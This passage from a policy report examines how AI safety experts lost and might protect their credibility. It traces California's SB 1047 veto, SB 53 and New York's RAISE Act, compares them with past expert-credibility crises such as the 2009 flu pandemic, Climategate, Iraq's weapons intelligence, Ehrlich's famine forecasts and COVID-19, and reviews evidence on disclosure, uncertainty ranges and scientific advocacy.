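More than 100 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other companies urged Newsom to sign the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) names Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, among the signatories. Signatories who still worked at OpenAI or Google were publicly contradicting their employers, which makes them more credible than a company asking for rules that suit it.

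The companies also avoided the part of the bill that was hardest to attack, its protections for whistleblowers. The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) found that Meta, Microsoft and Google said little about them in their long letters to lawmakers. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told the reporter that in 2022 he saw Microsoft give an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without approval, and that such protections might have stopped or exposed the breach.

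### Votes and polls

The state senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed it on 28 August by 48 to 16. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, and the final record differs because members can change their votes afterwards. The senate approved the amended bill the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition grew over the summer even though the bill had become weaker, but most legislators still voted for it despite the charges against its supporters.

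Both sides claimed the public. Supporters cited a poll, commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, in which 77% of likely voters backed mandatory safety tests, as *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024) reported. Later polls asked about the bill by name:

| Who paid for the poll | How the question described the bill | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation (three polls) | Companies must run safety tests and are liable for catastrophes if they took no proper precautions | 59–70% | 13–25% |
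| California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill | A new agency could fine small start-ups tens of millions of dollars, and companies might leave | 28% | 46% |

The institute's poll question left out the bill's costs, and the chamber's left out its benefits. The chamber's question also referred to small start-ups, which the bill exempted unless they spent at least $10 million on computing for a single model. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill and were reacting to the description they were given. The polls show that Californians like safety tests and dislike fines on small companies, and Newsom could cite them whether he signed or vetoed the bill.

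### The veto

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) gave three main reasons for his veto. The bill regulated models based on their size and cost, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. It applied strict standards to large models even for basic tasks, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings. And it was not based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

The first two reasons imply opposite faults, since the bill covered too little if small models are dangerous and too much if large ones do mostly harmless work. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, objected that a developer cannot keep a dangerous model safe by telling users what not to do with it. But Newsom's point about small models was accurate. State officials could have adjusted the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million floor.

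Newsom did not question the supporters' honesty or mention their funding. He agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" and rejected the view that there was no problem to solve. In May he had told an audience that it was important to respond when inventors such as Hinton insisted on regulation. He seems to have believed the experts about the danger but doubted their remedy.

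Newsom may have had reasons for the veto that he left out of his public message. He opened it by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Shortly before the veto, he had also spoken of the bill's "chilling effect" on open-source developers, one of the industry's main arguments.

Leading Democrats made it easier for Newsom to side with the companies. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, told Wiener in a letter that she rarely commented on state bills (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She made the distraction charge, objecting that this bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely neglected existing harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Eight members of Congress then asked Newsom for a veto. After the August amendments, members wrote again to their counterparts in Sacramento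 that substantial problems remained. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". Fortune (2024) noted that Wiener was interested in her seat and might have to run against her daughter.

The charge that the bill's supporters were "ill informed" questioned their knowledge rather than their honesty, and it probably hurt them more than anything about effective altruism. But the people making it partly relied on one another. According to *Lies and deception*, an article critical of the campaign against the bill, the members of Congress and Li made false claims about the bill, Pelosi cited both approvingly, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi and the other members. A governor who treated these as separate judgements would have counted some of the same evidence several times.

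One veto isn't enough to determine how much each cause mattered. Most likely, industry opposition gave Newsom a reason to veto the bill, senior Democrats made the veto politically safe, and the bill's design gave him a justification he could defend publicly. If the experts' standing had been the main obstacle, the bill would probably have struggled in the legislature too.

### The working group, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

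Crouse (2024), in *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, reports that Newsom announced alternative measures along with the veto. The most important was a group of experts to advise on rules for the most advanced models. Its leaders were Li herself, Berkeley dean Jennifer Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who heads the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank.

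The group published its final report in June 2025. It recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders test their models, and that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports. It favored combining computing thresholds with other measures. It also found that evidence of AI's potential to help novices build weapons had grown even since its March draft. On this point, Bengio and colleagues were right to predict in August 2024 that the case for the bill would become clearer within a year.

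Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53, and he expanded it to follow the report. The legislature passed it in September 2025, as the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter reported in *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Newsom signed it on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with over $500 million in revenue |
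| Safety standard | Reasonable care, and no release at unreasonable risk | The company publishes and follows its own plan |
| Outside audits | Every year | None |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
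| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 resembles what Anthropic asked for in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting safety incidents, but it omits the liability for catastrophes that Anthropic had offered in exchange.

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that was much closer to SB 1047 than the final law. It banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments dropped the ban and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

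### Messenger, evidence or content

Mostly the same people were behind SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener wrote both bills, and two of the three sponsors were the same. The third, Secure AI Project, replaced the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. Nick Beckstead, who had run FTX's Future Fund, co-founded Secure AI Project. If ties to effective altruism had defeated SB 1047, that choice of sponsor should have hurt SB 53 more. Li's presence on the working group must have reassured people who had trusted her objections, and Newsom could say he was following advice he had asked for. But New York's bill became law without a working group.

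The evidence did change, for example when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections against biological misuse in May 2025. The new evidence may have helped persuade both governors to sign a law. But it does not explain why they signed weaker laws than the experts had first proposed, since stronger evidence of danger should lead to stronger laws.

The content of the bills is the explanation that best fits the facts. Both states ended up with laws that require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but impose no general duty to keep dangerous models off the market. Politics also changed in 2025, when Trump revoked Biden's AI order and Republicans in Congress tried to freeze state AI laws, which gave Democratic governors another reason to act. That may explain the timing, but it doesn't explain the weaker terms well. A lawmaker can vote to make companies publish their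 safety plans without believing the experts' warnings of danger.

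## How other expert communities lost credibility and what they did about it

Experts in other fields have faced accusations similar to those made against the supporters of SB 1047, and in several cases enough time has passed to see whether they recovered. Each of the five cases below matches one source of lost credibility. These cases are famous because something went badly wrong, so they probably exaggerate how much an ordinary mistake or undeclared interest damages credibility.

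### Undisclosed ties: the 2009 influenza pandemic

On 11 June 2009 Margaret Chan, director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO), declared an influenza pandemic. Some governments had signed contracts that committed them to buy vaccine once she did. The virus turned out milder than many experts had feared. A year later *WHO and the pandemic flu "conspiracies"* (Cohen and Carter, 2010), published in the *BMJ*, a medical journal, reported that drug companies had paid some of the scientists who advised WHO on pandemic influenza. WHO had not disclosed the payments. *WHO swine flu advisors had links to drug companies* (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2010) added that, partly because of WHO's guidelines, governments had spent billions on antiviral drugs, many of which lay unused.

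WHO denied that the companies had influenced it. It had already asked an outside committee, chaired by Harvey Fineberg of the US Institute of Medicine, to review its conduct, and it published the report in 2011. The committee found no evidence that commercial interests had affected any decision. WHO had held back the declaration until the virus was undeniably spreading in several regions. The committee also thought critics were judging the early warnings with hindsight. In August 2009, for example, President Obama's science advisers had described a scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths. The middle of that range was five times the later estimate of deaths, but nobody could have known that when governments had to order vaccine.

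The committee criticized WHO more strongly for how it handled suspicion. WHO had kept the names of its emergency committee members secret for more than a year to protect them from outside pressure. When it finally published the names, it also disclosed that five members and an adviser had declared possible conflicts of interest. WHO considered none of these serious enough to exclude anyone, but by then people had assumed worse. WHO had also changed its online descriptions of a pandemic without notice, which made some critics think it had secretly loosened the definition.

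Surveys suggest that most of the loss of trust came before the *BMJ* article. *Dramatic change in public attitudes towards vaccination* (Peretti-Watel, Verger and colleagues, 2013) reports that the share of French adults with unfavourable views of vaccination rose from 9.6% in 2005 to 38.2% in the 2010 survey, which ran from October 2009 to June 2010. Opposition was already about 31% in the first month, peaked at 40–41% in December and January, and had dropped back to 31% by June, when the article appeared. Half of the opponents specifically mentioned the pandemic vaccine, of which France had ordered 94 million doses and used fewer than 6 million.

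*Longitudinal Investigation of Public Trust in Institutions* (Bangerter, Krings and colleagues, 2012) surveyed the same 602 people in Switzerland in the spring of 2009 and again a year later. Trust fell for seven of the eight kinds of institution in the survey. WHO had one of the largest falls, but was still the second most trusted, behind medical organisations. Undisclosed payments can't have caused much of the decline in either country, because few people knew about them. People first came to believe that experts had exaggerated the danger, and the payments then seemed to explain why.

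Santé publique France's *Vaccination* (2025) shows what happened to French opinion afterwards:

| | 2000 | 2005 | 2010 | 2014 | 2016 | 2019 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults favourable to vaccination | 91% | 90% | 61% | 79% | 75% | 74% | 83% | 80% |

French opinion had recovered more than half of the loss by 2014, but it has never returned to 90%. WHO's reforms probably didn't cause the recovery. The Fineberg committee recommended that WHO disclose advisers' interests when it proposes to appoint them, allow the public to comment during a probationary period and hire an ethics officer. WHO has since named the members of its emergency committees from the start, but few people in France would have heard about that change.

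The criticism may also have made WHO too cautious. WHO did not declare the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa an emergency until August, months after it began. CMAJ, a Canadian medical journal, describes WHO as "smarting from criticism that it had been alarmist" over influenza. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* also connects the delay to the earlier overreaction. WHO had other motives too. In leaked messages described in CTV News' *Politics played no role in Ebola emergency declaration*, senior staff worried about diplomatic relations, mining interests and the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO said that the press had misread the messages.

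WHO could require disclosure because it appointed its advisers. Nobody appoints most AI safety experts, so each organisation decides what to reveal. The influenza experts also learned within a year how deadly the virus was, much sooner than AI safety experts can expect to learn how dangerous AI is.

### Errors that opponents could use: climate science in 2009

In November 2009 an unknown hacker released more than 1,000 emails between climate scientists from a server at the University of East Anglia in England. Opponents of climate policy picked out phrases that seemed to show scientists manipulating data. Several inquiries found no fabrication, though one criticised the university's scientists for not being open enough with people who asked for their data.

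A real mistake came to light in the same weeks. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, had written in 2007 that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. That date was far too early. Scientific American reports that the claim came from work that had not been peer reviewed. According to Deccan Herald (2010), the IPCC had also not taken existing research or its own expert reviewers' comments into account, so it had missed a chance to catch the error.

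The error took up one paragraph of a 938-page volume and did not affect the evidence that people are warming the planet. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, made matters worse by calling an Indian government report "voodoo science" when it questioned how fast the glaciers were melting. Two months later the IPCC admitted that the date was wrong.

In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council, a body set up by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. Its report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), recommended an executive committee that could act between annual meetings. According to Science News' *Academies recommend that IPCC make changes*, the reviewers also wanted more openness and limited terms for the eight most senior officials. They told the IPCC to give numerical probabilities only where it had enough evidence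 to support them, advice that many AI safety experts would find hard to follow. In 2011 the IPCC set up the committee and adopted a conflict-of-interest policy and a procedure for correcting errors.

*Climategate, public opinion and the loss of trust* used a national survey from December 2009 and January 2010, and found that the emails had significantly reduced Americans' belief in global warming and their trust in scientists. Trust fell mostly among people who were politically conservative or strongly individualistic, and Americans as a whole still trusted scientists more than any other source on global warming. The emails also affected some people with relevant training, as American television weather forecasters became less sure that the planet was warming.

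Few Americans paid close attention to the emails. Stanford University's *Trust in Scientists* reports that in June 2010 about a third of Americans remembered hearing of them, and 71% of those could not recall any details, which leaves about one American in ten who could. In a regular survey by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010, but the recession probably contributed to that. The share was back to 70% by September 2012, although it slipped again the following year.

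The inquiries seem to have mattered more to officials than to the public. Texas, Virginia and others relied on the emails and the IPCC's mistakes when they petitioned the US Environmental Protection Agency to reconsider its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health. The agency examined the emails itself and rejected the petitions in July 2010. Officials who wanted to keep using climate science could point to several independent investigations when opponents challenged them.

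AI safety experts would have less independent evidence to point to after a similar scandal. Thermometers, satellites and ice cores all show warming, so one bad paragraph or rude email does little to weaken the case for it. The case that people could lose control of AI depends more on argument and on judgements by people who know one another. Leaked emails in which those people coordinated their public estimates would therefore be stronger evidence against them than the East Anglia emails were against climate science.

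### Overconfidence that suited the client: Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies told Congress that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. President Bush wanted to remove Saddam Hussein, and their assessment gave him a reason. After the invasion in March 2003, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

The analysts had much weaker evidence than their wording implied. Their claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one defector, code-named Curveball, who later admitted he had lied. The State Department's analysts doubted the nuclear claim, but the public version of the estimate left out their dissent. Few members of Congress read the full classified text.

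Many people suspected that politicians had dictated the conclusions. According to a leaked British memo from July 2002, the head of MI6 had returned from Washington with the impression that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". An American presidential commission found in 2005 that nobody had forced analysts to change their judgements, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. Both accounts can be true, since analysts can try to please policymakers without being told to.

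Congress reorganised the intelligence agencies in 2004, mainly in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The law also called for standards of analysis and for someone to monitor whether analysts met them. The first version of the standards took effect in 2007. The current one is *Analytic Standards* (2022), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees all the agencies. Analysts have to describe how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions, consider other explanations and state how uncertain they are.

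It is unclear how much the standards improve the analysis. In *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman point out that the standards work only if reviewers apply them consistently, if they capture good reasoning, and if good reasoning produces accurate judgements. In two controlled experiments, they found obstacles to applying the criteria reliably. There is some evidence, however, that analysts became more independent. In November 2007, although the Bush administration was pressing for action against Iran, the agencies reversed a judgement from two years earlier and concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003.

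Policymakers' loss of trust shows most clearly in how they vote. In August 2013 Britain's intelligence chiefs judged it highly likely that the Syrian government had attacked civilians with chemical weapons, and Prime Minister David Cameron asked Parliament to support military action. He told members that the Iraq episode had "well and truly poisoned" public opinion, and they voted against him by 285 to 272. Some objected to the plan rather than the intelligence. But ten years after the invasion of Iraq, others still disbelieved the intelligence chiefs, whose judgement about Syria was sound.

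US intelligence agencies regained credibility by making a correct forecast. From late 2021 the United States warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, and it published an unusual amount of secret intelligence to support the warning. Many European officials were doubtful, and an American reporter brought up Iraq's weapons when asking the State Department for proof. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and France's top general soon conceded that the Americans had been right and his own services wrong. The analytic standards, by then 15 years old, may have helped the analysts get Ukraine right, but it took the invasion to convince the doubters.

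The comparison with the intelligence agencies fits AI safety experts less well than their critics suggest. The agencies told a president what he hoped to hear, while most AI safety experts are telling the Trump administration what it does not want to hear. Where these experts are overconfident, their claims are more likely to suit donors and colleagues.

### Failed dates: Paul Ehrlich's famines

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines killed a few million people that decade. New varieties of wheat and rice greatly increased harvests, including in India, which Ehrlich had thought could not feed its growing population.

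When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can often say that their warning prompted the work that prevented it, as with the Y2K repairs. Paul Ehrlich had ruled out that defence in *The Population Bomb* by writing that the famine deaths would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". Plant breeders had also started work on the new high-yield wheat more than 20 years before his book.

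The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, and in 1980 he offered to bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 of each. If the bundle cost more than $1,000 after ten years, allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich would. By 1990 the price had fallen by more than half, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

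Simon's supporters have treated the cheque as proof ever since, but the result depended heavily on the dates, as metal prices were high when the bet began in 1980. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, examined the price of the same bundle from 1900 to 2007 and found that Ehrlich would have won most such bets, by a wide margin. *Better lucky than good* compares Simon to an investor who sells borrowed shares hoping their price will fall. Five metals can easily rise in price by chance even if resources in general are getting cheaper, so Simon would have been safer betting on as many resources as possible. Ehrlich would still have lost a broader bet over those ten years.

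In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed a long list of new bets, and Simon refused them all. According to *Truth Serum*, he objected that the bets did not really measure human welfare. He compared his claim to predicting that athletes would do better at the next Olympics. Simon had a point, but so did critics who thought he was avoiding bets he might lose. Neither man's record on metals is much evidence about famine, and Ehrlich's famine forecasts are much better evidence against him than his loss of the metals bet.

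No survey seems to have measured what the forecasts did to Ehrlich's credibility. At a United Nations conference in 1984, the Reagan administration called population growth a "neutral phenomenon", which was close to Simon's view, but it had other reasons for changing US policy, including opposition to abortion. Scientists did not shun Ehrlich, who won the Crafoord Prize, one of the highest honours in ecology, in the year he lost the bet. John Holdren, one of the colleagues who helped him choose the metals, became President Obama's science adviser in 2009. A Republican senator questioned Holdren's own old forecasts at his confirmation hearing, and the Senate then confirmed him unanimously.

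Ehrlich did nothing to repair his credibility. In 2009 he and his wife, Anne, wrote that perhaps the worst flaw of *The Population Bomb* was that it had been "much too optimistic about the future". Opponents of environmental rules still bring up the famines he predicted.

Ehrlich was wrong about deaths, whereas AI forecasters' best-known mistakes have been about the dates of new capabilities. But his case suggests that one vivid prediction with a date can be remembered longer than decades of other work, and *AI 2027* runs that risk.

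### Overstated certainty: COVID-19

Health officials had to give advice about COVID-19 before they had good evidence, and they often sounded surer than they were. In February 2020 the US surgeon general told Americans to stop buying masks because they were "NOT effective" at protecting the general public. Five weeks later the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended that people wear them. In March 2020 WHO declared it a "FACT" that the virus was not airborne. A year later the CDC's director, Rochelle Walensky, said that vaccinated people "do not carry the virus", and her agency qualified the remark within days.

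Some experts also seemed to apply their advice selectively. In June 2020, more than 1,000 health workers and students signed a letter supporting protests against racism while officials were still discouraging other large gatherings. The signatories argued that racism was a threat to health. Many conservatives concluded that the rules for gatherings depended on the cause people were gathering for.

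Pew Research Center's *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (2026) gives the share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence that scientists act in the public's best interests:

| | April 2020 | December 2021 | October 2023 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and those who lean Republican | 85% | 63% | 61% | 65% |
| Democrats and those who lean Democratic | 91% | 90% | 86% | 90% |
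| All adults | 87% | 77% | 73% | 77% |

Republican confidence fell by 22 points in 20 months and has hardly moved since. The Survey Center on American Life (2023) reported a larger drop in a second survey, from 82% in January 2019 to 56% in May 2023. Pollsters differ in how they ask questions and choose samples, so the 56% may not be strictly comparable with Pew's figures.

Mistaken advice explains at most part of the fall in trust in scientists. Democrats heard the same statements about masks and vaccines, but their confidence in scientists barely changed. Republican leaders criticised the experts throughout, and Republican voters objected more to closed schools and vaccine mandates. *The surprising truth about trust in science* also notes similar falls in trust in police officers, business leaders and elected officials between 2020 and 2023. Errors probably damaged trust most among people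 who already had a political reason to hold them against scientists.

Education doesn't seem to have kept Republicans from losing trust in scientists. Pew Research Center found that 56% of Democrats with a college degree have a great deal of confidence in scientists, compared with 37% of those without one, but it found no such gap among Republicans. A Republican congressional aide with a good degree may therefore trust scientists no more than other Republicans do.

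The loss also affects whether people want scientists involved in policy. Axios' *Americans are divided over scientists' part in making policies* (2024) reports that Democrats are far more likely than Republicans to want scientists to take an active part in policy debates. An AI researcher who recommends a law may lose credibility with some Republicans who would have accepted the researcher's account of the danger.

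In August 2022 Walensky admitted that the CDC had not reliably met expectations and announced a reorganisation to make it faster and clearer. Pew found that 63% of Republicans had confidence in scientists the following month and 61% a year later. Pew asked about scientists in general, and the reorganisation may have improved the agency, but there is no sign that it restored anyone's confidence.

Health experts do not always lose credibility during a pandemic. In France, support for vaccination rose from 74% in 2019 to 83% in 2021, even though the government made daily life very difficult for people who refused the COVID-19 vaccine.

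In 2020, health officials asked people to stay at home, close businesses and keep children out of school. AI safety experts have not asked voters for anything comparable. They also have more time than the health officials did, so they have less excuse for sounding certain.

### Did procedure or events restore trust?

New procedures did not clearly restore public trust in any of these cases. French support for vaccination and American belief in global warming recovered substantially within about four years, but most people knew little about the original scandals and even less about the reforms. Trust more likely recovered because the controversies faded from the news. American intelligence agencies took nearly 20 years to regain trust, and did so only after a war proved them right. Republicans' confidence in scientists has stayed low for four years. But with only five cases and no comparison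 groups, nobody can rule out that trust would have fallen further without the reforms.

WHO's experience also shows that trust regained after one crisis may not last into the next. *The effect of COVID-19 on public confidence in the World Health Organization* compared 40 countries and found that trust in WHO fell when the COVID-19 pandemic began, nine years after the Fineberg report.

The reforms did more for people who already had reason to listen. An official at the Environmental Protection Agency could cite the inquiries into the climate emails in a legal document. A government that wanted to follow WHO's advice could say that independent reviewers had found no commercial influence. Policymakers have to justify relying on an expert, so an inquiry can help them even if it changes few voters' minds. The inquiry also has to be able to find fault. Because the Fineberg committee criticized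 WHO's secrecy, it was easier to believe that the committee would have reported any corruption it found.

Delay hurt both WHO and the IPCC. WHO could have named its advisers in June 2009 but waited until August 2010. Pachauri could have checked the glacier date before he insulted the people who questioned it. Neither step would have satisfied determined opponents, but in both cases the organisation made a modest fault look like a cover-up.

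Four of the five communities had an official body that could order an inquiry and change the rules. WHO and the IPCC answer to their member governments, and the US intelligence agencies and the CDC answer to the president and Congress. AI safety has almost nothing like this. The panel behind the International AI Safety Report could adopt a procedure for correcting its own errors, but it has no authority over the field's nonprofits, donors and company researchers. No one can order a review like Fineberg's of AI safety experts as a whole, or require them all to disclose their funding.

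Ehrlich's case is the closest match to AI safety in one respect. He spoke for himself, and no institution could retract his forecasts on behalf of other environmental scientists. Many of those scientists had never agreed with the forecasts, but opponents used the forecasts against them anyway.

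## Measures that could protect credibility, and the evidence for them

Nobody can order AI safety experts to reform, so they have to work out for themselves which losses of credibility they can prevent. One test is whether the loss would have happened even if they had behaved faultlessly, which would make it structural rather than avoidable. For example, Republicans would have distrusted international AI agreements however carefully experts argued for them, but Dan Hendrycks could have avoided much of the criticism over Gray Swan by declaring his stake sooner.

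Most cases are partly within experts' control, because opponents choose what to attack from what experts have done. David Sacks would probably have brought up Sam Bankman-Fried whatever the field did. How much that hurt a group depended partly on whether it had already published what it received from FTX and what it gave back.

One organisation's mistakes also damage the credibility of the whole field. If each of the field's roughly 45 organisations has a 10% chance of hiding something embarrassing, an opponent who investigates them all has a 99% chance of finding something. If every organisation cuts its chance to 1%, the opponent's chance falls to 36%, but if only half of them do, it is still 92%.

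### Disclosure and recusal

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest, but *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that it can backfire. In its experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins and earned more for accurate guesses. Better-informed advisers suggested values, and some of them earned more when the guess was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this exaggerated more than those who didn't disclose it, and the guessers didn't discount the advice enough to make up for it, so they earned less with disclosure than without. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports the same result from a later experiment with house prices in Pittsburgh.

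Some advisers apparently felt that listeners who had been warned could protect themselves, and some raised their figures to offset the discount they expected. An expert who opens by saying "I'm an advocate, so discount this accordingly" could do the same.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also pressure the listener to follow the advice. Loewenstein and colleagues describe a game in which some advisers gained if a player picked the worse of two prize draws. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of players followed the advice if the adviser hid the interest and 81% if they disclosed it. Players trusted the advice less after disclosure, but they didn't want to imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when they could choose in private or take time to think. Legislators can usually do both, so this pressure should affect them less.

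Another of these experiments gives honest experts more reason to worry. People listened to a recording of a doctor recommending a treatment, and they trusted him less if he disclosed that he would profit from it, although the advice was identical. Experts may still prefer to disclose a conflict of interest, despite the immediate loss of trust. They would presumably lose more trust if an opponent exposed the conflict, but these experiments didn't test that.

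Other researchers have found that disclosure works better when advisers have a reputation to protect or listeners can punish bad advice. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that those experiments made it unrealistically obvious when an adviser was lying, whereas most biased advisers believe what they say. Cain was defending his own earlier work, but the argument fits AI safety well, since most experts in the field seem sincere and nobody can check a probability of catastrophe.

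Disclosure may help most by discouraging experts from acquiring interests they would have to declare. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public disclosure rules have helped, they did so mostly by changing the behaviour of the people disclosing. An expert who already has an interest can let a colleague without one testify instead, but such a colleague may be hard to find in a field with so few donors. Giving up a stake can also be expensive, as it was for Hendrycks.

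Committees could also help by putting an academic who has no AI safety funding on the same panel as a witness from a group that Coefficient Giving funds. This would approximate the conditions of one study, in which listeners gave biased advice less weight when they received unbiased advice at the same time and knew which was which.

### Uncertainty in numbers

Many experts fear that admitting doubt will make them look incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a figure for British unemployment, the number of tigers in India or global warming. Some saw the figure alone, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". They then rated their trust from 1 to 7.

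| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| The figure alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| The figure with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| The figure with a verbal caveat | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The small drop in trust from adding a range could be due to chance, but the drop from the verbal caveat could not. The pattern was similar for immigration statistics, whatever people's views on immigration. The researchers also added a range to an unemployment figure in a live BBC News article and found no loss of trust among the readers who answered their questions.

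Even with a very wide range, people trusted the number about as much as those who saw no range. In one version, they read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. But trust in the number fell when the article gave the range without the central figure. An AI safety expert would therefore do better to say "about 5%, and I could defend anything from 1% to 12%" than "between 1% and 12%" or "it's very uncertain".

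These experiments measured what the public thought of official statistics about the present or the past. A minister may react differently to a range based on someone's judgement about the future. The ranges also didn't raise trust in the source, so they are better seen as a way to be honest without losing much trust than as a way to gain it. Ranges may also reduce the pressure to act, as frost probabilities sometimes did in LeClerc's salting game.

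### Forecasts with dates and scores

Critics can single out an expert's worst forecast when the rest are unpublished. A complete list of the expert's forecasts, with dates and scores, would show how typical the failure was and help experts get credit for the ones they got right. CeSIA's head thinks the field missed a chance to earn such credit when AI began solving the open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, because few people had predicted it publicly and collectively.

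Short-term forecasts can show quite quickly who understands the technology. Suppose an expert gives each of 16 unrelated developments an 80% chance of happening within a year, and a sceptic gives each 50%. If 13 of them happen, the result is about 29 times as probable on the expert's figures as on the sceptic's. In practice the evidence would be weaker, because 16 forecasts about AI would rarely be unrelated. One surprising model could settle several at once.

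It is less clear that policymakers would take notice. American intelligence agencies regained trust after they correctly forecast the invasion of Ukraine, but a war in Europe attracts far more attention than a benchmark score. CeSIA's head recommends registering predictions, but complains in the same essay that people don't care about forecasters' track records. Publishing a list of predictions also makes it easy for opponents to find the failures. An expert who is right 80% of the time will get about three predictions in 16 wrong, and one of those may become the headline.

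### Taking a position openly

Experts often avoid recommending laws for fear of seeming biased. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues tested whether this fear was justified. They had 1,235 Americans read a biography of an invented climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and a Facebook post attributed to him. Depending on the version of the post, he described new evidence, discussed several policies, called for action in general or backed a specific measure. The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, by one of the researchers, reports that he was about as credible when he argued for cutting emissions from coal power stations as when he only described evidence. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

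The researchers concluded that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate, according to Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*. Simon Donner, a climate scientist, cautioned in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) that the finding was not a "green light" to say anything without thought. One Facebook post is a mild form of advocacy, and because the sample was split among several messages, the experiment could have missed a small loss of credibility. It also didn't test partisan statements. In a later experiment with 3,700 Americans, fictional academics lost credibility as their political posts became stronger, whether they leaned left or right.

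Even when Wilson recommended nothing, conservatives found him less credible than other people did. If they see AI safety experts the same way, the experts won't gain much trust from Republicans by staying silent about policy. The nuclear result suggests that experts should worry more about which policy they recommend than about whether to recommend one. Asking for safety tests is probably like asking for cleaner coal power stations, while asking for a ban on superintelligence may be more like asking for nuclear reactors.

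Experts who advocate may also lose the respect of other scientists. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, treats this as a separate concern from losing the public's trust. Kotcher's survey can't show whether this happens. Other scientists' respect matters because officials who are unsure about a witness may ask another scientist.

### A research code for AI safety

After finding that alignment papers rarely cite outside checks, Navaie proposed a code of eight principles. Among other things, researchers would register their plans in advance, publish failed results, declare funding and conflicts of interest, and let an independent team try to break any major safety claim. The requirements would rise with the stakes, so someone exploring an idea would mainly have to label guesses as guesses, while a result that a company or government uses to justify releasing a model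 would have to meet the full code.

Some AI safety results would be dangerous to publish, so the code lets researchers withhold them or share them only with approved outsiders. A named committee would have to record publicly what kind of material it had withheld, why, and when it would review the decision. That would help with the suspicion that researchers cite danger to keep weak results from being checked.

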